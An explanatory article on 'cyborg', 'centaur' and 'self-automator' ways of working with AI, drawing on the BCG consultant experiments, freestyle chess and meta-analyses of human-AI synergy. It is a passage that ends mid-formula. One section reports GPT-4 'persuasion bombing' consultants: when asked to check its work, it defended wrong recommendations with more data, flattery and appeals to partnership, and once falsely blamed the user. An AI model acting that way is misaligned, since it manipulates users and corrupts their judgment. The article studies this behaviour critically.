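# Cyborg-style human-AI collaboration in expert work, and who made the decision

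## What is cyborg-style collaboration, and what is claimed for it?

In cyborg-style collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to every part of a task through continuous back-and-forth, so nobody can easily separate the person's work from the AI's. The term comes from research on how professionals use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When this work ends in a choice, such as a diagnosis or an investment recommendation, the result is a joint decision, meaning that both the person and the AI system contributed to it before it was final.

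For example, a doctor might see a patient who has had a fever for three weeks and is losing weight. She suspects tuberculosis and types the history into a language model. The reply lists other possible causes and includes a question about recent medical procedures, which reminds her that the patient had a tooth out the month before. Once she adds this, an infection of the heart valves moves to the top of the model's list. She had half thought of it already, because she thought she had heard a faint murmur. She asks for the case against it, rejects one objection, accepts another and changes the order of the tests. After twenty minutes she settles on a probable heart-valve infection and writes a two-line note with the diagnosis and the tests she wants. The hospital keeps the note, but nobody keeps a record of her exchange with the model.

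### Who chooses what, and who determines how

The doctor could have used the same model differently. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, classify ways of working with AI by who selects what needs to be done and who determines how it gets done. They based this classification on a study of 244 consultants who worked with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment, and defend the choice in a memo to its chief executive (Walsh, *3 ways to use AI*). Since the researchers set that assignment for everyone, "what needs to be done" is best read as the choice of steps within it, such as which figures to compare and which issue to settle first.

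| | The person determines how | The AI largely determines how |
|---|---|---|
| **The person chooses what is done** | Centaur | Cyborg |
| **The AI chooses what is done** | Empty in the study | Self-automator |

A centaur keeps both choices and hands the AI selected sub-tasks. In an example from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a consultant asked the model how to calculate a market's growth rate over several years, then used the formula it gave to do the calculation in Excel. The doctor would be a centaur if she asked for the diagnostic criteria for a heart-valve infection and applied them to the patient herself.

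A cyborg still chooses what to do but lets the model determine much of how it is done. The model drafts, analyses and generates options, and the person questions the output, adds data and sends it back for another round, as the doctor described above does. A self-automator gives up both choices. If the doctor had pasted the whole history into a single prompt and signed the diagnosis that came back, perhaps with a word changed, she would have been a self-automator. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan's readers that the team chose the name as a warning, because over time this habit can lead to the work being automated.

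Cyborgs made up 60% of the consultants, self-automators 27% and centaurs 14% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). None of the consultants let the model choose the steps while deciding for themselves how to carry them out. Candelon and colleagues explain this by saying that professionals who give up control over what to work on usually also give up control over how to do it. That may well hold for a consultant alone with a chatbot, but it is hardly a general law. A hospital could use software to decide which scans a radiologist reads first and still leave the reading entirely to her.

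The boundaries between the categories are vague. A cyborg gives the AI "significant" control over how the work is done, but no threshold defines "significant". The same person may also switch between categories. In *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, Ma (2023) describes writing his blog posts as a centaur, with GPT-4 producing only the tags, summaries and social media posts, and doing his modelling work as a cyborg. Yet in the modelling he conceives the model, the AI writes the code and he verifies it. This is a fairly clear division of labour and would pass for centaur work under the two questions. The labels describe pieces of work better than they describe people, and even then two careful users may apply them differently.

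### Where the words come from

The word "cyborg" began in space medicine. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed it for a human body extended by devices that regulate it without conscious attention, such as a sensor and pump that release a drug when blood pressure drifts from a set value. The devices would handle the routine of staying alive and leave the astronaut free to think, whereas in present usage the machine takes part in the thinking. Six months earlier, Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, had described something much closer to the doctor's twenty minutes. He wanted people to reason with a computer in real time, as they would with a colleague whose competence supplements their own. He had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and making other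 people's measurements comparable. "Centaur" came through freestyle chess, in which players may consult computers. In 2023, an article that Ma quotes at length, about an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, applied both words to work with language models. In that article, a centaur draws a clear line between human and machine tasks, while a cyborg intertwines them, for instance by beginning a sentence for the AI to complete. The experiment was not published in a journal until March 2026, as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. "Cyborgism" also became the name of a proposal for using language models in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A working paper of December 2025 added a third type, the self-automator, to the centaur and the cyborg.

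### The performance claim

People make two claims about cyborg-style collaboration. The performance claim is that humans and AI get the best results by working together. The inseparability claim is that someone looking at the result could not tell who made the decision.

Whether cyborg-style collaboration is "best" depends on what it is compared with. Researchers call it augmentation when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either alone. Suppose the doctor alone would reach the right diagnosis in 70 cases out of 100, the model alone in 85, and the two together in 80. This is augmentation, because the doctor gets ten more cases right, but it isn't synergy, and on accuracy alone the hospital would do better to use the model without her. Even synergy would not show that cyborg-style work is the best arrangement, because centaurs also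 combine a person with an AI and might do better.

Claims for joint work differ in what they compare it with, and some make no comparison. Licklider predicted augmentation, meaning that the partnership would perform intellectual operations much more effectively than "man alone". Valeriani, a researcher quoted in the 2019 University of Essex press release *cyborg working can improve decision making*, went further, saying that when people and machines work as peers "we get more than the sum of the parts". In the experiment behind the press release, participants tried to spot a particular face in almost three hundred images in the style of security footage, each visible for a fraction of a second, and then repeated the test with AI support. These instant yes-or-no judgements are very different from a diagnosis reached through twenty minutes of argument.

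*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, includes the claim that humans and AI do better together in one of its definitions. It sorts conversations by how much control the human keeps, using a scale from Shao and colleagues, and one of its categories is an "equal partnership, outperforming either alone". A reader can see from a transcript how the two parties shared the work, but not how well either would have done without the other, so anyone who applies the label has assumed the better performance without measuring it. A count of "equal partnerships" is therefore no evidence that such partnerships outperform either party alone.

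Those who applied the cyborg idea to office work make more cautious claims for it. In *I, Cyborg*, Mollick (2024) recommends becoming a centaur or a cyborg as the most valuable way to start using AI, without ranking either above the other. He used both approaches while writing a book. When he was stuck on a paragraph, he asked the AI for ten versions in different styles. He rarely used the text, but it helped him see how to continue. Candelon and colleagues recommend cyborg-style work for rapid iteration and creative exploration, and centaur-style work for high-stakes decisions that require accuracy, because the centaurs in their study were right most often. Diagnosis seems much closer to these high-stakes decisions than to rapid iteration or creative exploration.

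### The inseparability claim

Licklider also gave an early version of the claim that nobody could tell who decided. In his example, a person and a computer making a decision both come up with relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests a course of action that agrees with the person's intuition. Their contributions would "blend together so completely" that an analyst would find it difficult to separate them. He said this of many operations, but in others he expected the contributions to stay partly separable. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while machines would test models against data and do the clerical work between decisions. Much of what he anticipated would now count as centaur-style work.

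*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a paper on copyright, patent and tort law, goes further. It says that roles in intertwined human-AI processes have a fundamental "unmappability" and that the contributions are "irreducibly entangled". If that is right, legal rules that assume the chain of creation can be divided into separate contributions cannot be applied to these processes. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a position paper about accountability in work with AI, makes the narrower claim that the AI's indirect effects make the two contributions difficult to tell apart using the output alone.

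An observer can learn nothing about the model's part from the doctor's two-line note alone. She typed every word, so a method that traces who wrote which words would credit her with all of it. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) objects that such methods look at the final product and so miss how the person and the AI shaped the goals along the way. It proposes tracking the goals themselves as they change during the exchange. If the hospital had kept the transcript, an observer could see that the model asked about recent procedures before the doctor mentioned the tooth, and that the doctor herself reordered the tests. The transcript would still not show the half-formed suspicion she never typed.

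A full transcript might also surprise the doctor, who may sincerely remember the diagnosis as hers. *When No One Owns the Judgment* reports a finding by Kim and colleagues that AI may have little influence on the overall direction of a piece of work but more on small decisions that users do not always recognise.

The claim has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, that who decided cannot be told from the finished product, is plausible and partly a matter of record-keeping. The strong form is that even a complete record would not help, because the contributions cannot be separated. The doctor's case gives this some support, since she remembered the tooth because of the model's question, and the question depended on how she had described the case. This mutual dependence means the decision cannot be divided neatly into shares, but it does not rule out learning something about what each contribution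 changed.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Joint work can be excellent and fully separable. Imagine that the doctor and the model each write down, without seeing the other's answer, a probability that the patient has a heart-valve infection, and that the hospital combines them by a fixed rule:

joint estimate = w × doctor's estimate + (1 − w) × model's estimate

When w is one half, a doctor's estimate of 40% and a model's estimate of 80% combine to give 60%, with 20 points coming from the doctor and 40 from the model. If their errors tend to fall on opposite sides of the truth, the combined estimate can be more accurate over many patients than either estimate alone. That would be synergy, and the exact contribution of each would be on record.

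Entangled joint work can also be bad, because the back-and-forth that lets a person and a model correct each other also lets errors pass between them. The doctor's early suspicion of tuberculosis might have coloured her description of the case, the model's reply might have elaborated on that suspicion, and she might have mistaken the elaboration for independent support. No observer could then say whose mistake it was, and both might have done better alone. Candelon and colleagues saw something similar among their cyborgs, some of whom asked the AI to check its own work and were then persuaded by its confident defence of a wrong answer.

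Being unable to tell from a result who made the decision doesn't prove that any close collaboration took place, either. The same researchers warn that a self-automator who accepts the first answer and a cyborg who accepts the tenth, after long argument, "may look identical in the data" to companies that track only edits and acceptances. Their point is about ways of working rather than who decided, but it also applies to the doctor's note. A doctor who never opened the model, or one who copied its first reply, could have produced an identical note.

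### What "who made the decision?" can mean

Attribution means saying how far a decision is due to the person or to the machine, and people want it for different purposes. Someone who wants to know what caused the diagnosis is asking whether the doctor would have remembered the tooth and ordered the same tests without the model's question. Credit concerns who deserves praise, pay or authorship for a good decision. Moral responsibility concerns whom the patient could rightly blame if the decision was bad and the patient came to harm. Liability is legal responsibility for the harm, and it may fall on the doctor, the hospital or the company that supplied the model.

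Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The model's question helped to cause the diagnosis, but that does not mean the model deserves praise or blame for it. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) measured causality, blame and foreseeability separately. Better records would mostly help with the causal question. According to *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a record of who contributed what is evidence, but it cannot determine whether a contribution should reduce a professional's credit, or who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm.

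Some scholars would reject the question of whether the doctor or the model made the decision. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* reports their view that true collaboration requires shared intentions and moral agency, which AI lacks, so the model is a tool and not the doctor's partner. The paper replies that "collaboration" describes how the work functions, with sub-goals renegotiated as it proceeds, and does not imply that the model has a mind. The objection has most force for moral responsibility, where it matters what kind of thing the model is, but little for causation, since a faulty thermometer has no intentions either and can still be the reason a doctor reached the wrong diagnosis.

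## What happened when professionals worked this way?

The 244 consultants sorted into cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators almost certainly came from a larger experiment. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's non-managerial consultants. They randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it, so the AI is the likely cause of any large difference between the groups.

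About half of the consultants had to develop a new shoe for a neglected market, through up to 18 tasks that ranged from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without AI. Graders gave their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI.

The other half worked on the three-brand investment case, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a person's guidance. The spreadsheet of sales figures looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the accompanying interview notes.

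| Group on the brand case | Consultants | Chose the right brand | Score for the memo (1–10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 with prompting advice | 125 | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

The graders did not know which brand was right and scored each memo only on how clear, coherent and persuasive it was. Access to GPT-4 raised these scores even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. The consultants with AI were wrong more often and more convincing when they were wrong, which could mislead a chief executive who has only the memo to go by.

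Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this pattern a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks may look equally difficult to a professional, yet AI improves the work on one and damages it on the other. The consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they were doing.

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how 244 consultants from the same firm used GPT-4 on the brand case, and released the results as a working paper in December 2025. The two groups that had GPT-4 for that case also total 244 people. Candelon and colleagues, including Randazzo, summarised the paper in January 2026.

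### What the consultants did with GPT-4

The researchers had a time-stamped record of nearly 5,000 interactions and interviewed participants afterwards. They assigned the labels "cyborg" and "centaur" later, based on what the consultants had done. Nobody had told the consultants to work in either way.

Cyborgs used GPT-4 for every sub-task. In a typical session, the consultant might have started by splitting the problem into parts, for instance by asking about each brand's sales before asking which brand deserved the money. Some cyborgs gave the model a persona by telling it to answer as a particular kind of expert. They added data and had GPT-4 rerun the analysis. They pushed back when an answer conflicted with their own view, and pointed out contradictions between answers. They also asked the model to check its own work.

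Each of these moves depended on the previous answer. A consultant who asked for a second look at one brand may have done so because GPT-4 had just praised another. In the doctor's exchange with her model, each side's contributions likewise depended on the other's.

According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, centaurs used GPT-4 mainly to get general information about an industry, to find methods and formulas, and to improve text they had written themselves. They did the central analysis on their own. Some were uneasy about taking credit for work an AI had produced, and Walsh reports that their interviews suggested they wanted to avoid relying on it too much. So at least some of them kept their work separate from the model's partly for these reasons.

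Self-automators typically finished in one or two exchanges. Of this group, 44% submitted the model's answer unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. Based on the rounded percentages, that 44% was about 29 people, or roughly one in eight of those with GPT-4.

### Which style gave the best results?

Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and both did better than self-automators. But centaurs chose the right brand most often, so the performance claim fails in this case, at least for cyborgs.

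Candelon and colleagues and Walsh both give this ranking without percentages. The results of the larger experiment nevertheless put limits on what the percentages could have been, if the 244 consultants are the same people. Of the 119 consultants with GPT-4 alone, 84 were right, and of the 125 who also had prompting advice, 75 were right:

(84 + 75) / 244 = 159 / 244 ≈ 65%

Cyborgs and self-automators together were right between about 60% and 65% of the time, compared with 84.5% for consultants with no AI. The three groups that used AI had a combined accuracy of about 65%. Centaurs did better than the other two groups, so their accuracy must have been at least that high, and the accuracy of the other two together could not have been higher. If all of the roughly 34 centaurs were right, the other 210 consultants produced 125 right answers, or about 60%.

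The figure for cyborgs alone is less certain because it depends on how many self-automators were wrong. Cyborgs could have matched the consultants who had no AI only if almost nine in ten self-automators were wrong. That is possible, since GPT-4 tended to be wrong when it had only the files and the instructions. If fewer self-automators were wrong, the cyborgs did worse than the consultants who had no AI.

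The ranking also does not show that centaurs gained anything from GPT-4. They were the most accurate of the three groups that used it, but their accuracy could have been anywhere from 65% to 100%, so they may have done better or worse than the consultants who worked without it.

### Why checking with the model could make things worse

A companion paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, looks at why asking GPT-4 to check its own work left some cyborgs convinced of a wrong answer. According to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the paper's evidence comes from a log of 4,339 prompts and a group of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output on the brand case.

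When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually restated it with more statistics and supporting information. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and promises to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims to credibility and language that presented the exchange as a partnership. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data.

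The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

Simple probability shows why such a check is worth so little. Suppose a consultant thinks a recommendation is probably right and asks GPT-4 to verify it. If GPT-4 then defends the recommendation, her new odds that it is right should be:

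new odds = old odds × (chance of a defence if it is right / chance of a defence if it is wrong)

If GPT-4 would defend right and wrong recommendations equally often, the fraction equals one and her odds should not change. A consultant who started out 60% sure the recommendation was right should still be 60% sure after five confident replies. The danger is that they feel like five pieces of evidence. Looking up the disputed figure in the spreadsheet would be a much better test, because the result depends on the actual figure and not on what GPT-4 has already written.

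Downes, an outside critic of the study, objects that the researchers tested a 2023 model and that the case may have had no correct answer. He says that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor who challenged it. He is right that "accuracy" here means agreement with the people who designed the case. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the designers' answer from the same material. The comparison with a student also doesn't help the consultant much, because she wanted to know whether the recommendation was sound, and a student who defends an answer whether or not it is right would be a poor person to ask.

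Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that systems like GPT-4 are designed for "adoption and stickiness". The study gives weaker support to this explanation of why GPT-4 behaved this way, because a record of conversations can show that the replies became more insistent but not what the designers wanted. A model might produce the same replies because it had learned from human writing how people justify themselves, without anyone having intended it.

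These exchanges also make it harder to say who decided. Stackpole (2026) writes that they can blur accountability in decision-making. For example, a consultant might object to a recommendation three times and then accept it. The transcript would include her doubts and GPT-4's replies, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether she gave in because the argument was good or because she was tired of arguing.

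### Did the working style cause the difference?

The researchers assigned access to GPT-4 at random, but the consultants chose their own working styles. Centaurs may have been more accurate because centaur-style work is safer, or because better analysts preferred to work that way. Knowing the answer may also have led some consultants to the centaur style, since anyone who had already spotted the crucial detail in the interview notes would have had less reason to talk at length with GPT-4.

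The larger experiment gives some reason to take this seriously. All participants completed a similar case without AI before the brand case. Those who got the earlier case right were about 11 percentage points more likely to get the brand case right, and consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 points less likely to. If stronger or more experienced consultants were more often centaurs, part of the centaurs' lead came from their skill or experience rather than their method.

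The prompting advice may also explain some of the difference between styles. Candelon and colleagues write that participants were not given different instructions about how to work with the AI. But in the larger experiment, 125 of the 244 received material on how to use GPT-4 effectively. That group did worse on the brand case than the group without the material, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level and could be chance. The advice may have encouraged people to hand over more of the work.

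The small number of centaurs adds uncertainty. With only 34 people, each answer changes the group's accuracy by about three percentage points. If 26 of them had been right, their accuracy would have been 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 91%.

An experiment that randomly assigned consultants to work as cyborgs or centaurs would deal with most of these problems. Until someone runs one on this kind of task, it is reasonable to treat the centaurs' advantage as a plausible effect of their method but a poor basis for a general rule.

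The ranking may also depend on the model. Centaurs had an advantage in 2023 because GPT-4 had a weakness they did not share. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that any task may come within AI's abilities when a new model appears. If a current model could solve the brand case from a single prompt, self-automators would be right almost every time, and centaurs who insisted on doing the analysis themselves could at best match them.

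However, a stronger model does not necessarily help a worker more. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models performed seven work tasks on their own with how well their guidance helped a worker perform them. The model that was best on its own did not give the most useful help on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the worker without help ranked above every worker with help, and only one model's guidance was better than no guidance on average. The benchmark did not compare cyborgs with centaurs, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 working paper's ranking still holds. But its results are a reason not to assume that better models have made joint work reliably better.

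### What the consultants learned

Candelon and colleagues also claim that the three styles had different effects on skill. Centaurs improved their knowledge of the business problem, which the researchers call "upskilling". Cyborgs kept their domain expertise and became better at working with AI ("newskilling"), learning how to prompt it and when to push back. Self-automators gained neither kind of skill.

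These differences make sense, because people tend to learn what they practise. A centaur who asks for a formula and applies it has practised the calculation, whereas a cyborg has practised getting GPT-4 to do it. But the consultants with AI spent only about half an hour on the brand case. The transcripts and interviews can show which techniques they tried and what they felt they had learned, but not whether a skill lasted. To find that out, the researchers would have to test the consultants later, without AI if they were testing domain knowledge.

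A later experiment did test what people had learned. The BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, worked with researchers from Boston University and OpenAI to see whether consultants could use generative AI for tasks beyond their existing abilities, and they often could. Each participant did two of three tasks, then answered questions about all three. According to BizTechReports' *Generative AI Instantly Elevates the Aptitude of Knowledge Workers*, participants who had done a coding task with AI scored no better on a question about coding than those who had not done it. Participants had not been told they would be tested, and more practice might have changed the result. The experiment also did not compare working styles. Still, it shows that people can complete a task with AI without learning how to do it, which makes the claim about self-automators easier to believe and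 means the claims about the other two groups need more evidence.

If the claim about skills is right, accuracy could fall in the long run. The centaurs and the consultants without AI could solve the brand case because they could analyse a business themselves. A junior consultant who always lets GPT-4 do that analysis may lose the ability to notice its mistakes, or never develop it.

### When specialists' proposals became harder to tell apart

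The brand case had one right answer, which makes it a hard test for joint work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) studied a more open-ended problem, product development. Between May and July 2024, they ran one-day workshops with employees of Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company, and analysed the results of 791 participants. Some were research and development specialists, others worked on the commercial side, and all worked on real problems from their own business units.

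The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one technical and one commercial specialist. Participants with the tool received an hour of training in how to use it.

People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This is strong evidence of augmentation, and it fits the shoe assignment, where GPT-4 also improved creative work. AI helped mainly by improving people's initial ideas. It helped much less with choosing the best idea, where human judgement remained useful. This counts somewhat against the view that person and machine should share every step, because AI's help was concentrated in one step.

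Neither this experiment nor the one with consultants tested AI working alone, so neither could show synergy. A proposal written entirely by GPT-4 might have been worse than the joint ones, or just as good.

The Procter & Gamble experiment also bears on whether an observer can tell who contributed what. Without AI, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, so a manager could have used a proposal as a clue to its author's background. With AI, both groups wrote more balanced proposals on average, which made this difference much less visible, although a manager might still have guessed some authors' fields.

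This supports the weak form of the inseparability claim, that readers can't tell from the finished product who decided. A good marketing plan in a chemist's proposal might once have suggested that a commercial colleague had helped her. Now GPT-4 might have produced the plan, or the chemist might have devised it after marketing came up in GPT-4's output, and the proposal would look the same either way.

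The researchers could still tell what AI had contributed across the whole group. They had assigned it at random, and comparing proposals written with and without it showed that AI made them more balanced. But they could not tell from this comparison how much of any one chemist's marketing plan was her own. For that, they would have to examine her exchange with the tool, which they had recorded.

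## When do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

Chess players could test for synergy early, because a chess program can play a whole game without a person's help.

### Freestyle chess

In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a chess match in León, Spain, in which each had a PC running chess software. They drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010) recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The software spotted tactical errors for both players, so Kasparov's skill at calculating no longer gave him an advantage.

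In June 2005, the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two machines running Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, failed to reach the quarter-finals. When four players were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest chess player in the world. Four days later, two American amateurs won. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen used three computers and had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, far below any grandmaster's.

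Kasparov credits Cramton and Stephen's skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concludes that a weak player with a machine and a better process can beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Chess players call such teams centaurs. But by the two questions Candelon and colleagues ask, Cramton and Stephen look more like cyborgs, because they chose what to examine and the engines largely determined how to examine it.

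This is suggestive evidence of synergy. Two players of that strength could not have beaten grandmasters unaided, and Hydra had failed without a human partner. But the amateurs' three computers did not compete on their own, and luck can decide a short knockout.

Later tournaments had more mixed results. A team running the Hydra hardware won the second tournament (ChessBase, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then came only sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). So at least some teams could still finish ahead of a very strong machine.

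Rajlich won twice, but he was the first champion to regain the title, and ChessBase reports that no earlier champion reached the final of the eighth event. If a better process won these events, the people who had mastered it should have kept winning. Perhaps their rivals had copied their methods, or perhaps chance had always played a large part.

Engines have since become much stronger. Friedel (2026), in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*, puts them at about 3600 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. In a reply to a reader, he cites an expert's estimate that a world champion with unlimited time could hope for one draw in ten games. These figures describe people playing against engines, so they don't prove that a person has nothing to add as a partner. A weaker partner can still help by noticing when the stronger one is wrong. But if an engine's mistakes are fewer and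 subtler, the person has less to correct and each mistake is harder to spot.

Enthusiasts have taken the chess result as a model for other fields. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, cite it alongside a project with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients at risk of returning to hospital. There, an algorithm outperformed human experts, and adding the experts' intuition improved it further, so a weaker partner can improve a stronger one. However, their "centaur" is a model that has learned from experts' intuitions, and no expert discusses individual patients with it. The result therefore supports combining human and machine knowledge but provides little evidence about working as a cyborg.

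### What hundreds of experiments show on average

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. The same researchers published a similar analysis in 2024, mostly of older kinds of AI.

To compare experiments that measure performance differently, they used a statistic called Hedges' g:

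g = correction × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and the correction slightly reduces estimates from small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the pair scored about 5 points higher.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis | 95% confidence interval in 2026 |
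|---|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Pair against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

On that test, people with AI would score about 5 points more than people without it, but 3.5 points less than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. On average, AI helps people, but an organisation that cares only about the measured result would do better to let whichever is better, the person or the AI, work alone.

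Some pairs did much better than that average and others much worse, since more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. The synergy figure also rests on far less evidence than the augmentation figure, because only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone.

Part of the variation seems to depend on who is better at the task. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, report that in the 2024 analysis, pairs beat the better party by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. Both can be true because a person working with a much stronger AI can do far better than they would alone while the pair still does worse than the AI would alone.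 If this pattern holds, better models will make it easier for people to improve on their own work (augmentation) but harder for a pair to beat the better party (synergy).

The kind of task matters too. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was negative for decisions and positive for creative work, such as producing a text or an image, according to *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). But the 2026 analysis found that AI alone clearly beat people at decisions, while the two were about equal at creative work. The difference in synergy may therefore be partly due to how well the AI and the people each performed alone.

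One result directly relevant to the cyborg style is that pairs did better on augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) when they divided the labour, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. The p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Similarly, among the consultants who used AI, the centaurs, who divided the work, were the most accurate.

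Relying heavily on this result would be a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many characteristics of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, and they call these analyses exploratory. In ten independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one p value of 0.031 or lower is about 27%. Experiments that divided the labour may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. The p value concerns only the difference between two groups of experiments, so pairs that divided the work could have done better than the others and still lost to the AI alone.

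The method also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different company rechecked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. But even with no errors found in 30 papers, up to about 10% of all papers could still contain errors.

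The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy figure could be too low, because the researchers compared the pair in each experiment with whichever party scored higher alone. When the two are about equally good, the higher scorer will often be the one that got lucky, which makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Leaving out unusual experiments also reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remained statistically significant.

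### How many disagreements must a pair settle correctly?

Arithmetic helps explain why synergy is rare. Suppose the doctor and her language model each answer a yes-or-no question about many patients, such as whether the patient has a heart-valve infection. She is right 80% of the time and the model 85%, and their errors are independent, so one being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. They keep any answer they agree on. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and they have to choose between the two answers.

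They are both right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases and both wrong in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. That leaves 29% in which they disagree: the model is right in 17% and the doctor in 12%. If q is the share of disagreements they settle correctly, then:

accuracy of the pair = 68% + 29% × q

The pair beats the model's 85% only if q is more than 17/29, or about 59%. Tossing a coin over every disagreement would give the pair 82.5% accuracy, which is better than the doctor but worse than the model. Always siding with the model would settle about 59% of disagreements correctly and only match the model's 85%. To do better, the pair needs some way to tell in which disagreements the doctor is more likely to be right.

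The task becomes harder if the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same textbooks. In the right-hand column below, each is as accurate as before, but they are wrong together in 12% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 77% |
| Only the doctor right | 12% | 3% |
| Only the model right | 17% | 8% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 12% |
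| Disagreements | 29% | 11% |
| Share they must settle correctly to beat the model | More than 59% | More than 73% |
| Accuracy if they settle every disagreement correctly | 97% | 88% |

When the person and the model make the same errors, they have fewer chances to correct each other, though their more frequent agreement may feel reassuring. Even perfect judgement about their disagreements would take them only three points above the model.

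In practical terms, the same condition means that when the model is more accurate than the doctor, the pair beats the model only if she is right more often than wrong when she overrules it. Suppose their errors are independent and she overrules the model in 60 of 1,000 cases. If she is right in 35 of them and wrong in 25, the pair gets ten more cases right than the model alone, and accuracy rises from 85% to 86%. If she is wrong more often than right, the pair does worse than the model. She can therefore improve on the model's results even if she is less accurate overall.

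### Is there a point at which shared errors rule out synergy?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that there is. They measure shared errors by their correlation, which is 0 when the errors are independent and rises as the two parties make more of the same mistakes. In the right-hand column above, the correlation is:

(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.15) / √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.63

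According to their theorem, above a certain correlation no rule that combines two answers and the confidence behind them can beat the better party. Their formula for this threshold has a serious limitation. When both parties have the same accuracy, a, it reduces to:

threshold ≈ a² / (1 − a)

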